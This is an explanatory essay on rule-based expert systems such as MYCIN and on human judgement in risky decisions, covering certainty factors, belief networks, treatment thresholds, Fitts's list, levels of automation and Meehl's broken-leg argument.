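# Expert systems and human judgement in high-risk decisions: history, evidence and research problems

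## What expert systems are and how they came to advise on risky decisions

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice by applying stored specialist knowledge to the facts of a case. Most of this knowledge consists of if-then rules, which programmers write with the help of people who are good at the task. Researchers at Stanford University built the earliest expert systems in the 1960s and 1970s, first for chemistry and then for medicine, and companies took up the method in the 1980s. Doctors, pilots and military crews have since used such advice in decisions where a mistake can kill someone. A person usually makes the final decision, or at least has a duty to step in, so the result depends on that person's judgement as well as on the program.

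Decision support is the broader term for any program that informs or advises the person who makes the decision, whether the program uses rules, statistics or something else.

### Rules, knowledge base and inference engine

The standard example is MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on antibiotics for severe infections. Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, began it at Stanford in about 1972 with the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and the pharmacologist Stanley Cohen. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the group's 1984 book on the project, divides an expert system into two main parts. The knowledge base stores facts and rules about the subject, and the inference engine chooses rules and draws conclusions from them.

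A rule joins one or more conditions to a conclusion. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives an English version of one that concerns meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. In slightly plainer words:

> If the drug under consideration is cephalothin, clindamycin, erythromycin, lincomycin or vancomycin, and the patient has meningitis, then that drug is definitely not a candidate.

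A drug for meningitis has to cross from the blood into the brain and the fluid around it, which is presumably why the rule excludes five drugs at once, but the rule contains only the conclusion. Most of MYCIN's rules left out causes, and *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the same book, counts this as a weakness. A definition, a causal fact (streptomycin can cause deafness) and a rule of thumb from bedside experience all had the same form in the knowledge base. Each rule did include a certainty factor, a number from -1 to 1 for how strongly the conditions support or oppose the conclusion.

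The inference engine contains no medical knowledge and only links rules together. If A implies B, and B implies C, it can conclude C from A. It can work from the known facts towards conclusions (forward chaining) or from a goal back to the facts that would settle it (backward chaining). MYCIN mostly worked backward. To establish whether erythromycin was still a candidate, the engine tried the rule above, which depended on whether the patient had meningitis. It then tried the rules that concluded a diagnosis, and if these didn't settle the question, it displayed a question for the physician. A consultation was therefore a series of questions, each displayed because a rule depended on the answer.

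Because the team kept the knowledge separate from the engine, they could add rules without rewriting the program. The collection grew from 200 rules to almost 500 by 1978. Specialists in infectious disease could also follow a chain of rules and object to a step in it, and Shortliffe could show them at each meeting what their latest rules led to.

The definition of an expert system is imprecise. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, point out that an autopilot performs well without an explicit store of knowledge, and that a payroll program embodies much knowledge about accounting and tax. Nobody calls either an expert system when it is built with conventional programming. The term depends more on how a program represents its knowledge than on how well it performs. It also covers familiar software for filling out tax returns, the example Defense Media Network gives.

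### What makes a decision risky

A risky decision is a choice among options whose outcomes are uncertain and some of whose outcomes are seriously harmful. Both halves count. A common way to put them together is to multiply the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

expected harm of an option = Σ (probability of outcome × harm of outcome)

The choice of an antibiotic shows why neither factor is enough alone. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* reports that gentamicin worked in the laboratory against 82% of the *E. coli* bacteria isolated at Stanford's hospital. A physician who gave gentamicin for an *E. coli* infection could therefore expect resistance in about 18 cases out of 100. The decision depends on the type of infection, even when this likelihood is the same. If the drug fails in a mild bladder infection, the patient has a few more days of discomfort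 and needs a second prescription. If it fails in a blood infection, the patient can die.

Often the physician did not even know that the organism was *E. coli*. A laboratory needed 24 to 48 hours or more to identify a bacterium from a culture, and a very sick patient could not wait that long for treatment. Giving several strong drugs at once to be safe also carried expected harm, since some are toxic and heavy use breeds resistant strains.

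Physicians made enough poor decisions about antibiotics to worry their colleagues. In a 1972 study reported in the same chapter, a panel of physicians and pharmacists reviewed the treatment of 340 patients who had received antibiotics in a community hospital. The panel judged 13% of the decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational. Specialists could have advised on the hard cases but were not always available, so the Stanford group saw a use for a program that could give such advice.

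Risky decisions in other fields have the same structure but are made at a different speed. A pilot whose course is converging with another aircraft's has seconds to react. A warship's crew can kill people by mistaking a harmless aircraft for a hostile one, or a hostile aircraft for a harmless one.

### From DENDRAL to language models

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum started DENDRAL at Stanford in 1965 to work out the structure of unknown organic molecules from the output of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules into fragments and sorts the fragments by mass. Lederberg's interest came from NASA's plans to look for life on Mars. Many AI researchers of the time were searching for general methods of reasoning, but Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) recall in *DENDRAL* that the project's team collected as much specific chemistry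 as it could. When the team showed an early version to the chemist Carl Djerassi, he saw how stupid it was, and they then asked what he knew about the problem that the program lacked. Sessions like this led to what is now called knowledge acquisition, the work of getting specialists' knowledge into a form a program can use.

Lindsay and colleagues call it debatable whether DENDRAL was the first expert system. Allen Newell, a founder of AI research, thought that DENDRAL had begun as a study of scientific induction and that people only gradually came to regard it as an expert system. He thought MYCIN had every feature that later became a cliché of the field.

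At the University of Pittsburgh, the computer scientist Harry Pople and the physician Jack Myers set out to build a program that covered all of internal medicine rather than one group of diseases. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, describe a knowledge base of more than 500 disease profiles and about 3,550 findings, which had taken 15 person-years to build. INTERNIST-1 scored diseases rather than applying rules as MYCIN did. A disease gained points for each of the patient's findings that it explained, and lost points for findings it left unexplained and for expected findings that the patient did not have. Miller, Pople and Myers judged the program not yet reliable enough for clinical use.

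Expert systems achieved commercial success with a task that put no lives at risk, configuring computers. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program, first called R1 and then XCON, that checked customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) VAX computers and worked out where each component should go in the cabinets. *R1 And Beyond*, a 1984 account by Polit, a DEC employee, dates the program's delivery to 1980. According to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a Middlesex University teaching page, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy, saving an estimated $25 million a year.

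Business opinion of expert systems changed quickly. The Butler Cox Foundation (1983), which published reports on computing for its member organisations, called them a technique still in a primitive state and did not expect them to revolutionise data processing within five years. Four years later it called them a major step forward, already at work in many business sectors, and warned that the chance to gain an advantage from them would not last long (Butler Cox Foundation, 1987). The military also funded AI research. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) traces most American support for the field from the 1960s to the 1990s to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Strategic Computing* (Roland, 2002), a history of DARPA's large AI programme of 1983–1993, titles its chapter on AI "The Search for the Generic Expert System".

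The decline began in 1987, the year of the second Butler Cox report. The market for Lisp machines, the specialised computers on which many AI programs ran, collapsed that year, and the military programme cancelled new spending on AI in 1988, according to the chronology in *AI winter*, an archived reference article. In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) followed up by telephone on commercial systems from a 1987 catalogue. Most had fallen out of use by 1992, while about a third continued to thrive. The market as a whole turned out to be about a tenth of the $4 billion that forecasters had predicted. *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a survey of British organisations, also found that expert systems were used very little, and often in routine roles.

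Rule-based software stayed in use, mostly under other names. Hospital prescribing software uses rules to warn of allergies and dangerous drug combinations. The collision-warning equipment that airliners began carrying in the early 1990s applied written rules to the tracks of nearby aircraft.

Large language models now do much of the advising. These programs learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. They are a kind of learned model, meaning that their behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that people wrote. Qayyum, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *SpheriCity*, observe that people increasingly use conversational AI in complex fields that depend on specialist knowledge. They also cite a view of such programs as successors to expert systems that people can use through ordinary language. Their prototype answers questions using 36 reports, about 2,800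 pages, on how cities manage materials and waste. It retrieves relevant passages, has a language model compose an answer from them, and shows page references beside the text, because a language model can invent facts and omit its sources. Six specialists rated prepared answers to 13 questions, so the study provides evidence about design but not about how often people act on such advice. The need for page references reflects a difference from MYCIN, since a language model has no list of rules that a specialist could read and correct.

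### Ways to divide the work

The program's role in the decision matters as much as its contents. The Stanford group tried several possibilities, on paper or in code, before arriving at MYCIN.

Cohen's earlier project, MEDIPHOR, was an alarm that warned of drug interactions. An alarm reports a condition and leaves the person to work out what to do. It needs only fairly narrow knowledge. Its weakness is that it interrupts people whether or not the condition matters for their patient.

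After six months on MEDIPHOR, the group planned a program that would monitor physicians' antibiotic prescriptions and warn of unsuitable ones. This would have been a critic, or critiquing system, which comments after a person has made a decision, and only if it finds a likely error. The plan proved harder than it looked because the program would have needed a specialist's knowledge of how to choose antibiotics and would have had to collect data from three separate hospital computers.

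A program that needed that much knowledge could give the advice directly, so the team made MYCIN a consultant. The physician opened a session, typed in the facts of the case and received a recommendation. The team no longer had to connect the three computers, but physicians had to do a good deal of typing. The program also could do nothing about the mistakes of physicians who felt sure of themselves and never opened a session.

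Airliners use a stricter arrangement, in which the crew must follow the program's instructions. When two aircraft are about to come dangerously close, their collision-avoidance equipment tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. Pilots must comply at once, even if an air traffic controller tells them otherwise, unless the manoeuvre would itself endanger the aircraft. The crews have no time to discuss the instructions, which work best if both obey.

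XCON decided by itself how to configure each order, a job that technical editors had done before, and DEC's staff supervised it by correcting and extending its rules. An accuracy of 95–98% over 80,000 orders means that between 1,600 and 4,000 orders contained errors. A manufacturer can tolerate that because a technician can fit a missing part later. The same error rate would be far more serious in a program that chose drugs for patients with blood infections, with nobody checking each case. A program that only advised physicians might still be useful at that error rate, provided that they caught most of its bad recommendations. Researchers would have to study physicians to find out whether they do, because inspecting the program cannot show it.

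### Why the kind of evidence matters

A program helps a patient only if its advice is right, the advice reaches someone in time, that person makes a better decision because of it, and the better decision benefits the patient. In each kind of study, researchers observe some of these steps and assume that the others happen.

Comparisons on written cases test only a system's advice. MYCIN did well in these comparisons, and its makers had intended from the start to try it on hospital wards. *Major Lessons from This Work* records that they never did, and that they retired the knowledge base on infectious disease in 1978 despite the good results, so nobody found out whether patients would have fared better with it. Miller and colleagues acknowledged the same gap for INTERNIST-I. Once they had improved the program, they wanted to run a prospective clinical trial, which follows new patients forward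 in time, to compare it with clinicians on accuracy, cost-effectiveness and danger to the patient.

Laboratory experiments include the person who receives the program's advice. Researchers can deliberately make some of the advice wrong and count how often people follow it. A good program can improve or worsen decisions in such a study, since people may accept its errors and reject its sound advice. But participants know that no patient will die and no aircraft will crash, and they usually have time to read the screen.

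In a working hospital, the same program may have no effect. Physicians may not open it, its warning may appear after the nurse has given the drug, or it may be right mainly in cases where the physicians were already right. Accident investigations can show in detail how one such failure happened, but not how common it is. Gill's survey points to further causes that have little to do with the quality of the advice. The commercial systems he traced fell out of use mostly because users had not accepted them, the developers had left, or the company's priorities had changed, not because the systems had missed their technical or economic targets.

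## How a rule-based program weighs uncertain evidence

Most of the rules that specialists gave the MYCIN team had exceptions. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of the team's 1984 book, reports that the specialists would say a finding "suggests" a conclusion or "lends credence to" it. The program had to carry this uncertainty from the physician's answers through to its choice of drugs. Its designers invented certainty factors to do this, and these became the standard method in rule-based programs. Critics then worked out on paper, without any patients, which assumptions the numbers depend on and when they are misleading.

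### From the goal to the drugs

*Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reproduces a session about a real patient at Stanford, a 34-year-old man whose physicians treated him without the program's help. His neurological symptoms pointed to meningitis. A smear of the fluid around his brain and spinal cord had shown no bacteria, and the laboratory had not finished the culture. He was already receiving cephalothin, one of the five drugs that MYCIN's rule on meningitis excludes.

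Every session began with one goal rule, which Shortliffe gives in full. In plainer words:

> If some organism requires treatment, and the program has also considered organisms that no culture has shown, then list the drugs that might work and choose the best. Otherwise report that the patient needs no treatment.

The inference engine could not apply this rule until it had settled the first condition, so it searched for rules that determined whether an organism requires treatment. One of them depended on whether the organism was significant, meaning a cause of disease rather than a contaminant. Five more rules dealt with significance. One of these stated that an organism is probably significant if it comes from a normally sterile part of the body, so the engine had to establish where the culture came from. No rule could determine this, so the engine displayed a question about the culture's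 source.

Two routines produced this backward chaining by calling each other. The first checked a rule's conditions one at a time. When a fact was missing, it called the second, which either displayed a question or found rules that could supply the fact and passed them back to the first. For laboratory results, the program prompted the physician first and tried its rules only if the physician did not know. For matters of judgement, such as whether an earlier drug had worked, it tried the rules first. As soon as one condition failed, the program dropped the rule and skipped any questions needed only for the remaining conditions. To avoid endless loops, it also skipped any rule that depended on a fact it was already trying to establish.

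The designers made one exception to this order. The program always asked first for the patient's name, age, sex and race, because physicians found it annoying when these basic questions came later.

The session on the 34-year-old had 43 numbered entries. After the 40th, the program listed four bacteria that treatment should cover: *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and *Diplococcus pneumoniae*. It noted beside each that the evidence was only clinical, because no laboratory tests had yet detected any of them. The program used the last three entries, on allergies, kidney function and weight, to choose drugs and doses.

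For each organism, the program chose drugs using a table of how often each one had worked against Stanford's samples. The early version that Shortliffe describes treated drugs within five percentage points of each other as equal. It kept a drug the patient was already taking if that drug might work, and otherwise broke ties using the specialists' ranking of the drugs. It then looked for a drug that covered several organisms at once. Finally, it applied rules about allergies, age and other reasons not to use a drug, and started again if they excluded a first choice.

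For this patient, the program recommended ampicillin with gentamicin, in doses calculated from his weight of 70 kg. When the user rejected ampicillin to see what would happen, the program offered gentamicin with penicillin. A physician could also enter a prescription for comparison. In a second session, about a three-year-old girl, the user proposed carbenicillin alone, and the program rated it below the two drugs it had recommended. MYCIN could therefore critique prescriptions to some extent, but only when a physician opened a session and requested the comparison.

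### The answers to WHY and HOW

Entry 35 was a question about whether the man had caught meningitis in hospital. The user typed WHY, and the program printed the rule it was trying to apply. It listed five conditions as already established, including that the infection was bacterial and that the man had not had neurosurgery. The sixth condition was that he had caught the infection in hospital. If the answer was yes, the rule would add evidence for several bacteria, including *E. coli* with a factor of 0.75.

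The user then typed HOW and the number of the condition about a bacterial infection. The program listed seven rules that had supported this condition, with strengths from 0.19 to 0.98. When the user typed HOW for the patient's age, the program referred to the user's entry of 34 years.

Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe the record behind these answers. During a session the program built a tree of its goals, linking each goal to the rules tried for it and each rule to the smaller goals it had raised. WHY moved up the tree and HOW moved down. At a later question about burns, the user typed WHY twice. The first answer was a rule linking serious burns to *Pseudomonas*, and the second was the goal rule at the top of the tree.

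Scott and colleagues expected physicians to accept a program more readily if it could explain itself. But MYCIN printed a record of the rules it had used, and most of its rules left out causes. A rule's author could attach a justification and a medical reference, which users could print. The choice of drugs was harder to explain at first, because the programmers had written most of it as ordinary code, which the explanation routines could not process. They later rewrote it as rules.

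### How certainty factors combine

MYCIN attached a certainty factor to each rule and to each fact about the patient. Physicians could qualify an answer with a whole number up to 10, which the program divided by 10. Shortliffe explains that whole numbers were easier to type and discouraged people from reading them as probabilities.

The program combined the factors as follows:

- If a rule requires several conditions together, take the smallest of their factors. If any one of several conditions will do, take the largest.
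- To apply a rule, multiply the rule's own factor by the factor for its conditions.
- If two rules support the same conclusion with factors X and Y, the result is X + Y − XY.
- If both count against it, the result is X + Y + XY.
- If one supports it and the other opposes it, the result is (X + Y) / (1 − min(|X|, |Y|)), where the bars mean that the minus sign is ignored.

Suppose a rule with a factor of 0.8 requires that an organism stain in a certain way (factor 1.0), be rod-shaped (0.8) and grow in air (0.6). The conclusion's factor is the smallest of these three multiplied by the rule's factor, or 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If a condition's factor was 0.2 or less, the program treated the condition as not established and dropped the rule, to avoid pursuing very weak evidence.

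Heckerman, in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, an encyclopedia article, shows the arithmetic with a story about a burglar alarm. Mr Holmes is away from home when Dr Watson telephones to say that Holmes's alarm is sounding. Watson likes practical jokes, so his call supports "the alarm is sounding" with a factor of only 0.5. Mrs Gibbons, a more reliable neighbour, reports the same thing, and her call has a factor of 0.9. Together they give

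0.5 + 0.9 − (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.95

Another rule, "if the alarm is sounding, there is a burglary", has a factor of 0.99. The factor for a burglary is therefore 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.94.

The formula for conflicting evidence dates from about 1977. Before then, the program added up the support for a conclusion and subtracted the total opposition. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes a case in which eight or nine rules bring the support to 0.999 and a single opposing rule has a factor of 0.8. Subtraction leaves 0.199, just under the threshold of 0.2, so one rule cancels all the others. The new formula gives more than 0.99.

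### Why the designers avoided probabilities

The team had first meant the numbers to be probabilities. Medical programs usually used Bayes' theorem, which starts from how common a disease is and revises that figure for each finding. This method needs many numbers, most of which hospitals had not collected. To keep the task manageable, programmers generally assumed that a patient had exactly one of the listed diseases and that, for a given disease, the findings were unrelated to one another. Heckerman recalls that these assumptions were often false and that certainty factors were an attempt to avoid them.

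Certainty factors also required less from the specialists, who supplied one number per rule instead of two or more. The team left out how common each organism was, arguing that when many organisms are possible and nothing is known about the patient, each has a small probability. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* concedes that this argument fails for yes-or-no questions, where one of the two answers must start with a probability of at least 50%.

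In 1976 Adams, in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, showed that the designers had rebuilt a good part of probability theory while trying to replace it. They had defined the factor for a supporting piece of evidence as the share of the remaining doubt that it removes:

CF = (probability after the evidence − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

Using this definition, Adams derived most of the designers' rules for combining evidence from ordinary probability, provided that the pieces of evidence were independent. The designers had not stated that condition, and it severely restricts the factors that can be assigned. In his example, a disease has a probability of 1 in 11, and a finding with a factor of 0.7 raises this to 8 in 11. A second, independent finding can multiply the probability by at most 11/8, because a probability cannot exceed 1, so its factor must be below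 0.04. A specialist who wrote the second rule separately would have no reason to choose so low a number.

Adams also found that the factors can rank two hypotheses in the wrong order. If evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 80% to 90%, it removes half of the remaining doubt, so the factor is 0.5. If evidence raises another from 20% to 80%, the factor is 0.75, even though this hypothesis is still less probable than the first.

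MYCIN nevertheless did well when evaluators compared its advice with specialists' advice. Adams thought this was probably because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple, and he warned that the method could fail in other fields. Victor Yu, who was writing MYCIN's meningitis rules in 1976, gave many of them factors below 0.2, in steps of 0.05, and relied on their cumulative effect. His colleague William Clancey objected in an email to the group that nobody had a sure sense of how 0.05 differed from 0.1.

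Clancey and Greg Cooper tested the point in 1979 by rerunning ten meningitis cases with every factor in the rules rounded to a coarser scale. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1 (and the matching negative values), the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the recommended drugs changed in only three. With steps of 0.2, the drugs did not change in any case. One antibiotic often covers several organisms, so an error in the list may do no harm. The test covered only ten cases and measured whether the advice was stable, not whether it was right, but it supports Adams's guess that MYCIN worked in a field where such errors did little harm. MYCIN's designers doubted that the method would work in a program that had to name a single best diagnosis.

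### Two ways the factors mislead

Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, proposed a new definition that fits the designers' formulas better than their own did. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For a ratio λ of 1 or more,

CF = 1 − 1/λ

and for a ratio below 1, CF = λ − 1. Watson's 0.5 then corresponds to a ratio of 2, and Mrs Gibbons's 0.9 to a ratio of 10. Bayes' theorem multiplies the ratios of independent pieces of evidence, which gives 20, and a ratio of 20 corresponds to a factor of 0.95. The designers' formula for two supporting rules gives exactly the same result.

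On this reading, a certainty factor measures a change in belief rather than a probability. People easily confused the two, partly because under the original definition the factor for a rare condition is close to the condition's probability after the evidence is considered. If evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis from 1% to 50%, the factor is 0.49.

The new reading also showed that the method requires two pieces of evidence to be independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, which Heckerman considered rarely the case in practice. He gives the example of identifying an unknown aircraft from its speed, its size and the heat it gives off. These clues may be unrelated among aircraft of one type, but "not this type" covers everything from fighters to cargo planes, and in that mixture a fast aircraft is also more likely to be small. Certainty factors therefore required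 a stronger assumption than the Bayesian programs their designers had wanted to improve on, which needed independence only within each type.

The first failure arises when one effect has several possible causes. Holmes remembers that an earthquake can set off his alarm and turns on the radio. A news report of an earthquake should make him less worried about burglars, because an earthquake would explain the alarm. Under the program's rules, however, the report counts as evidence for a burglary, because the report supports an earthquake (0.9998), an earthquake supports the alarm (0.95), and the alarm supports a burglary (0.99). Added to the two telephone calls, the report raises the factor for a burglary from 0.94 to 0.99.

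A programmer might add a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary, with a factor of −0.7, but a report of an earthquake would also lower Holmes's belief in a burglary when nobody had telephoned and the report was irrelevant. The only complete fix within the method is to write a separate rule for every combination of calls and news, and the number of combinations doubles with each new piece of evidence.

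The second failure occurs when several pieces of evidence come from the same source. After the nuclear accident at Chernobyl, a person might have heard on radio and television and read in a newspaper that thousands of people had died. If all three reports came from one telephone interview, they are worth little more than one report. The formulas treat them as three independent reports, so if each has a factor of 0.5, they combine to 0.875. A physician can make the same mistake by counting a program's advice as a second opinion when it rests on the same test result as the physician's own.

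Heckerman traces both failures to a property that rules have in logic. If two lines are parallel, they do not meet, no matter how we learned that they are parallel or what else we know. An uncertain rule lacks this property because it summarises circumstances that its author left out. For example, we can infer a burglary from an alarm that a neighbour reports, but not if an earthquake explains the alarm. The team had valued separate rules because they could add one without rewriting the rest, but when the rules were uncertain, keeping them separate reduced accuracy.

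### Belief networks

A belief network is a diagram of uncertain facts in which an arrow from one fact to another means that the first directly affects the probability of the second. In Holmes's network, arrows run from burglary and earthquake to the alarm, from the alarm to each telephone call, and from earthquake to the news report. Each fact has a table of probabilities. The alarm's table has four entries, one for each combination of burglary and earthquake. The alarm sounds with probability 0.95 if there is only a burglary, 0.2 if there is only an earthquake, 0.96 if there are both, and 0.01 if there is neither.

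The missing arrows matter as much as those in the diagram. There is no arrow from burglary to Watson's call because a burglary affects whether he telephones only through the alarm. Given the arrows and the tables, a program can calculate the probability of any fact from any set of observations. Heckerman sets the initial probability of a burglary at 1 in 10,000. His numbers give the results below, shown beside those from the certainty factors.

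| What Holmes has heard | Certainty factor for a burglary | Probability of a burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.01% |
| Both calls | 0.94 | 0.16% |
| Both calls and the earthquake report | 0.99 | 0.06% |
| The earthquake report only | 0.94 | 0.01% |

The two columns measure different things, but they should at least move in the same direction. In the network, the earthquake report lowers the probability of a burglary when there is an alarm to explain and leaves it unchanged when there have been no calls. The certainty factor rises in both cases, and the earthquake report alone raises it to 0.94, the same value that two neighbours' calls produced.

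A network handles the Chernobyl reports in a similar way. Its builder draws arrows from the interview to the three reports, so the reports affect belief in the deaths only through the interview. Once the listener knows what was said in the interview, another report of it doesn't change that belief.

Networks also suit the way specialists think. MYCIN's rules mostly ran from symptom to disease, because the program is given symptoms and has to infer the disease. Heckerman cites research showing that people are more comfortable judging from cause to effect. How often meningitis causes a stiff neck is fairly stable, but the share of stiff necks due to meningitis depends on how common meningitis and the other causes are. A network's builder can enter the numbers in whichever direction is easier.

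A network needs more numbers than a set of rules. Holmes's network needs 12 probabilities where the rules needed five factors, and the table for an effect doubles in size with each added yes-or-no cause. A network also depends on its builder drawing the right arrows. If the builder does not know that three reports share a source, the program will count that source three times, as the rules did.

Shortliffe, MYCIN's principal designer, came to accept the case for belief networks. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman concluded that these networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors and offer a promising way to build expert systems. *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning* (1999), a commentary on the original paper about certainty factors, describes MYCIN's mixture of rules and numbers as a forerunner of belief networks.

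### From a score to a decision

Holmes still has to decide whether to rush home, and neither column of the table is enough to make that decision. A physician with a program's score has the same problem, for two reasons.

A score for the strength of the evidence leaves out how probable the disease was beforehand. On Heckerman's reading, a certainty factor of 0.95 multiplies the odds of disease by 20. The program would display 0.95 both for a patient whose initial probability was 0.1% and for one whose initial probability was 10%. The first patient's odds would rise from 1:999 to 20:999, a probability of about 2%. The second patient's would rise from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of about 69%.

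The other reason is that the right choice depends on what each mistake would cost. Pauker and Kassirer introduced the standard way of including this in 1975, as *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* recounts. *The threshold model revisited* sets out their model, which gives a value to each of the four possible outcomes: treating or not treating a patient who has the disease or does not. If p is the probability of disease, then

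value of treating = p × (sick, treated) + (1 − p) × (well, treated)

value of not treating = p × (sick, untreated) + (1 − p) × (well, untreated)

Let B be the benefit of treating someone who is sick, which is the first value in the top line minus the first in the bottom line. Let C be the harm of treating someone who is well, which is the second value in the bottom line minus the second in the top line. Treating is then the better choice when

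p × B > (1 − p) × C

and solving for p gives the treatment threshold:

p > C / (B + C)

If treatment helps a sick patient nine times as much as it harms a well one, then B = 9, C = 1 and the threshold is 10%. When the probability of disease is 2%, the expected benefit of treating is 0.18 and the expected harm is 0.98, so the physician should not treat. When it is 69%, the expected benefit is about 6.2 and the expected harm about 0.3, so the physician should treat. The same score of 0.95 therefore supports opposite decisions for the two patients.

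The threshold also depends on the disease and the drug. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that physicians may treat malaria, which can kill quickly, even when it is not very probable, but want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. If B were 1 and C were 9, the threshold would be 90%, and a physician should not treat even the patient at 69%.

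The formula is simple, but someone has to supply values for B and C. These values combine survival, side effects and the patient's own wishes, and two careful physicians may disagree on them. The formula also assumes a single choice between treating now and not treating, but a physician can often order another test first.

MYCIN cut off its list of suspected organisms at the largest gap between their certainty factors instead of calculating such a threshold. The specialists allowed for harm by building it into the factors themselves. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives the example of the rule about *Pseudomonas* in patients with burns. Other organisms can infect burns, but this one often kills and resists most common antibiotics, so the specialists gave it extra weight to make sure that treatment would cover it. The factor then combined how likely the infection was with how much it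 would matter. If a safer drug against *Pseudomonas* had come on the market, someone would have had to lower the factor, even though the infection was as likely as before.

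## When a person and a program together can do better than either alone

A physician has usually examined the patient and formed her own opinion by the time she reads a program's score. She can follow the score, ignore it or try to combine it with her own opinion. Complementarity means that a person and a program together decide better than either would alone. Even a skilled person and an accurate program achieve this only if they make mistakes in different cases and the person recognises often enough which answer to believe.

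### Fitts's list

Early theory mostly avoided this problem by giving each task to one side or the other. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control, which compared people with the machines of the day in 11 statements. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint them. In slightly plainer words:

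| People are better at | Machines are better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
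| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Taken literally, the list means that engineers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. Expert systems fit this scheme badly. They chain rules together, which is deduction and so a strength of machines on the list, but choosing an antibiotic for a very sick patient also takes judgement, which the list assigns to people. Other entries are out of date, since computers now store far more than anyone can remember and learned models draw general patterns from examples, which is a form of induction. Fitts's group had expected such changes and warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do.

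Critics have objected to comparing people and machines in this way. Nehemiah Jordan accepted in 1963 that the facts in such lists were correct. But he argued that if engineers can describe a human ability in the same terms as a machine's, they can replace the person with a machine, so the method tends to design people out of the system. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, object that automation changes the work that remains, because people adapt their skills and routines to the automation. (MABA stands for "men are better at" and "machines are better at".) Bainbridge (1983) had already argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operator, who usually keeps responsibility for abnormal conditions.

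Fitts's group anticipated much of this. They cautioned against assuming that people can monitor a complex automatic machine and take over when it breaks down, and noted that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose some skill in flying by hand. Fitts himself later called the list trivial and somewhat misleading, but De Winter and Dodou defend it as a fair approximation of what engineers do automate. They also point out that the critics' emphasis on teamwork does not settle whether to automate a given function. Their defence is reasonable, but it does not help a physician who has diagnosed one disease when the program has diagnosed another. Both have performed the same function, and she has to decide what to do with the two answers.

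### Levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different extent.

A ten-point scale describes how much of a decision or action is left to the computer. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before acting. At level 10 it decides and acts without involving the person.

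MYCIN reached about level 4 at the deciding stage, since it recommended drugs and left the prescription to the physician. It automated almost nothing at the first stage, because the physician had to type in the facts. By contrast, airliners' collision-avoidance equipment tracks nearby aircraft itself, predicts a conflict and selects a manoeuvre, but the pilots fly the manoeuvre.

The scale describes who has authority but cannot show whether a given arrangement will produce better decisions. Later writers have tried to match the arrangement to the problem. *Challenges of human–machine collaboration in risky decision-making* (Xiong, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reviews one such proposal, by Saenz and others (2020). Under this proposal, when a problem is well defined and the danger is severe, the machine does the task and people act as sentinels. When the problem is open and the risk is low, people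 and the machine pass the work back and forth. But a sentinel has to watch an automatic process and step in when it fails, and Fitts's group doubted that people could do this.

### The broken-leg argument

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known reason for a person to overrule a program that is more accurate on average in his 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction. In his example, a formula uses a professor's age, academic field and introversion to predict whether he will go to the cinema tonight, and puts the probability at 90%. His doctor then reports that he has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would keep to 90%. The formula may be excellent, but it doesn't include broken legs because they are too rare to matter in most of the cases studied.

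Medicine has many "broken-leg" cases, in which a person knows an important fact that the program lacks. A physician may know that the laboratory mixed up two samples, or that the patient will not take tablets. Xiong and colleagues argue similarly that people should stay involved in risky decisions, because machines handle rare and highly uncertain cases badly, while people can draw on experience to adapt.

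Meehl did not regard the argument as a general licence to overrule formulas. A broken leg is easy to verify and almost settles the question, but most of the reasons clinicians have for departing from a formula are much weaker. In 1989, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust argued that clinicians who are free to make exceptions make too many, and so spoil more predictions than they correct.

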